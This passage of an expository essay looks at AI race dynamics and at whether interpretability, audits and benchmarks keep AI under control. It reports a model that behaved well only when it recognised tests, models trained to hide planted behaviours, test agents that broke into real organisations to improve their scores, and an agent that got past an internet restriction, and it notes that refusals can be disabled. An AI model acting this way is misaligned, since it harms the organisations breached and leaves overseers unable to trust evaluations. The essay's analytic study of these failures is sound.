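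Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built a more general model of this trade-off. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with a story in which researchers discover how to make many AI systems safe at little cost and tell every company and government. A few years later, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the systems that companies deploy are "just as risky" as before. This can happen in the model if competitors trade the added safety for better performance. The story shows that competitors could cancel out the entire safety gain, but it isn't evidence that they are likely to.

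Extra risk-taking can offset a safety improvement only if people were already holding back for the sake of safety. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, made this point and doubted that AI developers were holding back much. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, so safety research reduces risk without being offset.

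### A race through time

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper dated November 2026, estimates how large the offset might be in an imagined race among three AI laboratories. The race lasts from the point at which AI can automate the engineering of machine learning until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

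where *F* is how capable the AI is and *S* is how much safety knowledge the laboratories have. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having such a system at all, which builds up every month. The other term is the danger of training a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both, and in Gan's example a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

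Going slower therefore lets the laboratories learn more about safety before they reach each level, but it also exposes them to the danger there for longer. If they learned nothing about safety in the meantime, slowing down would only increase the risk. With Gan's figures, the learning matters much more than the longer exposure. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that held them all to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

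Gan then supposes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. This increase cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. With larger improvements in safety research, the laboratories' response cancels up to about a third.

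This is close to what researchers have usually found on the roads, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The calculation shows that a partial offset is consistent with those assumptions, but it doesn't measure how real laboratories behave.

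The total risk may rise even when one competitor becomes safer. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same model to two countries, the leading country can limit the monthly risk from its own AI while its rival keeps racing. This makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it makes a catastrophe more likely overall, because the rival can catch up when the systems are most dangerous. Peltzman similarly worried about pedestrians, who had no protection from drivers who felt safer.

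### Seeing a rival stop

Competitors may find it easier to hold back if they can see others doing the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both stop, the danger ends and they continue to profit from what they have built.

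A firm gains by continuing if doing so raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. For example, another month is worthwhile if it adds 3% to profits and carries a 2% risk, but not if the risk is 4%. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where doing so would be unprofitable even if its rival had stopped. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

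If a rival is slow to learn that a firm has stopped, the firm may fall far behind before the rival reacts. Both firms may then race until there is a disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did. Faster news prevents this, but each firm would still like to stop second, so both may go somewhat too far before stopping.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With very little trust, the firms always race to disaster, while two rational firms with a lot of trust are very unlikely to do so. In between, either outcome is possible, and slightly better monitoring can make things worse. A firm that will hear quickly when its rival stops loses less by waiting, so it may wait instead of stopping first. Even faster monitoring solves this problem by making it safe to stop first.

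Transparency looks better in one model than in the other partly because Fudenberg and Koh focus on what a rival is doing, while Armstrong and colleagues focus on what it is able to do. An inspector could report that a company has stopped training a new system without revealing how close its rivals are to catching up.

Competitors could also share the technology itself. In Gan's model, if all laboratories immediately publish every advance in capability, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model leaves out foreign rivals and people who would misuse what they read. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more limited bargain, in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes hold without enforcement.

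### What people did in a race

The results about races are all deduced from assumptions. Researchers have observed risk compensation on the roads, but nobody has measured how much of a safety gain rival developers of a dangerous technology offset by taking more risk. An experiment published in July 2026 comes closer, because it put real people in a simple race.

Theories differ on what a competitor will do when it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) predicts that a country that is behind will avoid a risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model predicts that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

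In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

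The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. People played with practically the same caution whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The title refers to a pattern the researchers noticed afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

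The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 65% chance. But some pairs may have been bolder than others. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

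The experiment may also test risk compensation, since people whose maximum risk was only 10% had less to fear from choosing Unsafe. Their choices differed from those of the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, the 10% group chose Unsafe less often, while the signs of the test results and the main regression indicate that it chose Unsafe more often, as risk compensation would predict.

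An unsafe winner in this game also lost only their own earnings, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. Shared danger might make people more careful, out of concern for others, or less careful, because they bear only part of the harm. A better test would make the danger shared and introduce a safeguard halfway through the race. Researchers could then measure how many more Unsafe choices people made afterward and how much of the safeguard's benefit was left.

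## Artificial intelligence: does studying it keep it under control?

Competitors racing to build a technology may skip precautions they know would help. AI developers may not even know which precautions would help, because people can build an AI system without being able to explain how it works. Hawking asked whether anyone would be able to control AI in the long run. The companies that build AI also study it, so their record gives some evidence on whether study keeps up with development.

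### Grown more than built

Programmers write the features of ordinary software, such as the option to tip a driver in a food delivery app, but nobody writes the abilities of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model contains billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Developers have it attempt a huge number of continuations, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the next attempts. Eventually the model can summarize a contract, but people can learn almost nothing about how it does so by reading the numbers.

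Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He calls the lack of understanding of how they work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is an exaggeration, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But aspirin stayed the same while doctors gained experience with it, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

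AI developers can make a model more capable without knowing what happens inside it, although Bacon thought that people who don't know the cause can't produce the effect. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders had helped to show that a model becomes predictably more capable if developers make it larger and train it on more data. Developers have this capability knowledge but no equally simple method of control. Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

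Developers can still test how a model behaves, but if they are worried that it might deceive them, its answers are poor evidence. Amodei compares relying on those answers to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

### Building it in order to study it

Anthropic exists partly because its founders believed that safety researchers need the most capable models. *Core views on AI safety* gives several reasons. The most serious dangers, such as skilful deception, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods don't work on small models. One method, called debate, has AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right, but weak models argue too badly to test it. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing everyone else will probably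 require evidence from large models.

Anthropic admitted that research meant to make AI safer involves a difficult trade-off, because it could bring dangerous systems sooner. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system more intelligent than people. The company's job would then be to prove that and help persuade the world to stop developing such systems. But this scenario might look just like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore concluded that people should act as if the pessimistic scenario may be true until they have enough evidence that it is not.

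The software designer Andy Matuschak found the argument unpersuasive. In his notes on the document, he objects that it hardly discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that this happened at Anthropic. According to the post, the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models, then released models that the company described as advancing the frontier. The claim about private impressions is hard to check, but Anthropic said publicly in 2023 that it had held back its first model, Claude, and begun to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

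### Half the time at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply to a related argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of the race say that slowing down would gain little safety because safety research would slow down too. They argue that better models give researchers better things to study and can do some of the research themselves.

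Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each level of model before a stronger one replaces it. To test this with an assumption that favours racing, suppose safety research goes twice as fast at each new level because the models help with it.

| Level of AI | Safety research per month | Total in 12 months | Total in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
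| 1 | 1 unit | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 units | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 units | 48 | 24 |
| Before level 4 | | 84 | 42 |

Developers who spend six months at each level reach level 4 with half as much safety research as those who spend twelve. This would be true however much the models helped, because racing halves the research done at each level.

But after 18 months the fast developers have done 42 units of research and the slow ones 24. So racing produces more safety knowledge by a given date but less by a given level of capability. If the danger comes from the systems themselves, what matters is how much is known at each level, and racing makes things worse. Knowledge by a given date matters more if some other danger will arrive at a fixed time whatever the developers do, such as a hostile state reaching level 4 in 18 months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that other states are certain to race,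 and think that one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to do so.

They add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which has little value unless someone can then hold the system back. Competition makes that harder. The staff at Ignalina found the flaw in their reactor three years before Chernobyl, but their discovery did not prevent the accident. Other precautions, such as laws and treaties, take time, and better AI can't do much to speed them up.

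Anthropic could accept nearly all of this, because a company can need the most capable model without wanting the next one as soon as possible. But a company that always wants to study the most capable model has to keep up with its rivals. If three companies reason this way, each has to match the other two, and AI advances faster than any of them would choose. The argument for building a model to study it is therefore stronger for one laboratory than for an industry.

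### Looking inside

Researchers try to understand AI models better through *interpretability*, which means studying a model's internal workings instead of only its answers. They began with models that recognize images and found parts that responded to wheels or to cars. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their parts respond to unrelated words and ideas.

A tool called a *sparse autoencoder* partly untangles this by finding features, which are combinations of parts that each stand for one idea. According to Amodei, researchers found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but there may be a billion or more. They could also trace some chains of steps. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which leads to Austin.

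Amodei hoped that interpretability research would lead to something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025, he bet that it would get there between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the scan. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and Amodei asked other companies and universities to join in. He also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

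Better understanding could also lead people to use AI more. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models in some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. Wider use may be safe if the explanations are accurate, but convincing, inaccurate explanations will lead people to trust AI with decisions they had sensibly kept from it.

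Interpretability can also aid misuse. Researchers found that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single pattern of internal activity. The finding helped them understand refusal and showed developers that this safeguard was fragile, but it also showed that anyone with full access to a model could disable its refusals.

### How much can a scan rule out?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that his field could provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. The argument for interpretability is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda agrees that testing behaviour has this weakness, but he thinks examining a system's internal processes has equally deep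 problems. The tools make errors, and each part of a model does many jobs at once.

Proving that something is absent is especially hard. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda asked how researchers would know they hadn't missed the deception, and whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. He wasn't very confident that the problem would last, because AI systems might make breakthroughs in interpretability.

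He still wanted the research to continue, as one imperfect safeguard among several. A second check, like a backup part in an airliner, is most valuable when it fails in different cases from the first, and then even a fairly weak one can help.

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests and found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers didn't want) had fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of prompts, calculated a pattern associated with recognizing a test, and subtracted that pattern while the model was running. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

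The figure is Anthropic's own and may be inexact, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects. But it showed that the perfect score was misleading. The researchers discovered this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and their simple subtraction worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, a method the field had spent years on.

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully explaining how models work. The team said it was disappointed by progress toward that goal, including its own, and would try to solve particular safety problems with whatever method worked. So far, interpretability has been more useful for answering specific questions that researchers already had reason to ask than for providing the complete scan Amodei had hoped for.

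### An audit with an answer key

It is usually impossible to measure how well an audit works, because nobody knows what it missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got around this by planting hidden behaviours in models. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

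The auditor was another AI. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a steering method meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
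| Chat and a helper that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The best tool worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models given the more effective training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

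Even when a tool could find useful evidence, the auditor sometimes failed because it didn't use the tool or misread the results. The honesty method made models report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false reports.

These results probably overstate the tools' usefulness in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues told the auditor that there was a planted behaviour to find. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find at all. But the auditor was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they released the models so that others could repeat the experiment.

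### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than one that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on mistakes and oddities that models produced in ordinary use. In one case, a model said that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when it would return numbers from 2 to 11. The misleading names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", evidently caused the error. The model made it in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were called "a" and "b".

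An AI investigator ran thousands of such inquiries, changing the prompt and counting the results. The researchers then gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some copies of this second AI could use one of three interpretability tools, each of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but their output almost never included the causal link between them.

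The two main models in this test were much smaller than the best commercial ones, and the predictor could only read their internal activity, not change it. Even so, the result casts doubt on how far success in audits of planted aims carries over to real audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism of one of the three tools, which describes a model's internal activity in English. Researchers can check the tool's account of a hidden aim only if they planted the aim themselves, so they cannot check its accounts of commercial models this way.

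The same experiment is also good evidence that studying AI can work. By changing one thing at a time, people learned what caused thousands of behaviours without reading the models' internal numbers. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that each investigation cost only $1 to $2, because an AI did the work. They also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the models' own answers, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. So AI can speed up research on AI, as Anthropic had hoped, at least where an experiment gives a clear answer.

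These studies support only part of the case for building the most capable models. Sheshadri's and Karvonen's teams studied models that anyone can download. But the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared because the model was capable enough to recognize a test, and nobody could have studied that problem properly in a model without this ability.

### When a safety score measures something else

Companies also report safety progress through *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better score on safety benchmarks meant a safer model or just a more capable one. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings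 agreed.

The measure, called Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, assuming no ties. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

The correlation with capability was far higher for two common tests of *alignment*, or how well a model does what people want. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. Tests of capability agreed with each other by 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, point to its higher alignment score, and claim progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this *safetywashing*.

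A high correlation means that the score would probably have risen without any safety research. It doesn't make the benchmark worthless, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. Both of these tests also measure which answers people like, so they were easy to criticize on these grounds. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a test good either. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

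Claude Sonnet 4.5 then showed a worse version of the problem. Its safety score improved because it was better at recognizing the test, though nobody at Anthropic was trying to mislead the public. A correlation can't establish whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. Researchers have since relied more on models with planted behaviours and on predictions they can check. Google DeepMind now judges interpretability methods by whether they succeed at tasks like these, but warns that the tasks can mislead too. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching only models that openly say they intend to lie.

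### Tests that reached real systems

To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try. In July 2026, OpenAI was running such a test with *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later said that its agents had probably done it during the test.

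METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, examined the agents' records and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently did so to get a better result. Hawking had warned of a similar danger from AI that is competent but not malicious.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly. The earliest incident happened in April, and the company reported a fourth in September.

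As at Chernobyl, people caused an accident while running a safety test. The testers wanted knowledge of effects, but they could get it only by letting the models use a dangerous capability, and their containment failed. Fortunately, these accidents were small enough to learn from. The same mistake with a more capable system, or one that could copy itself to other computers, might have been much harder to correct.

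Testers can avoid some of this danger by simulating the targets, so that a model that attacks the wrong one harms nobody. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation.

### Who waited?

The incidents led to the first significant pauses in AI development. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it classed the model's cyber capabilities as "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

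On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had written in 2025 that people could steer AI's progress but not stop it. He now proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

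OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

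These pauses show that companies can stop, even in a race and at some loss to themselves. But they mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, and the pauses that have ended lasted weeks, whereas Amodei thought in 2025 that a year or two might decide whether interpretability would be ready. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming is also about safeguards, so it could meet that condition without understanding its models any better. That may be reasonable, since strong containment protects people even from a model nobody can explain.

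Almost everything the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies. METR could examine the agents' records from July, but no outsider has confirmed how much training stopped or what changed before it restarted. Evaluators inside the companies could check this, which makes Amodei's first step more useful than it might seem. Without such checks, each company has to take its rivals' word that they have slowed down.

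Competition can also lead a company to drop a promise to pause. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models predict this behavior from a company with a rival close behind.

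Governments have not set a pace for AI development either. On 29 September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, but they have announced no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

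The best example of a builder waiting may be OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the release. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. The tests didn't explain the model's behaviour, but they gave OpenAI a reason to withhold it before it could harm the public.
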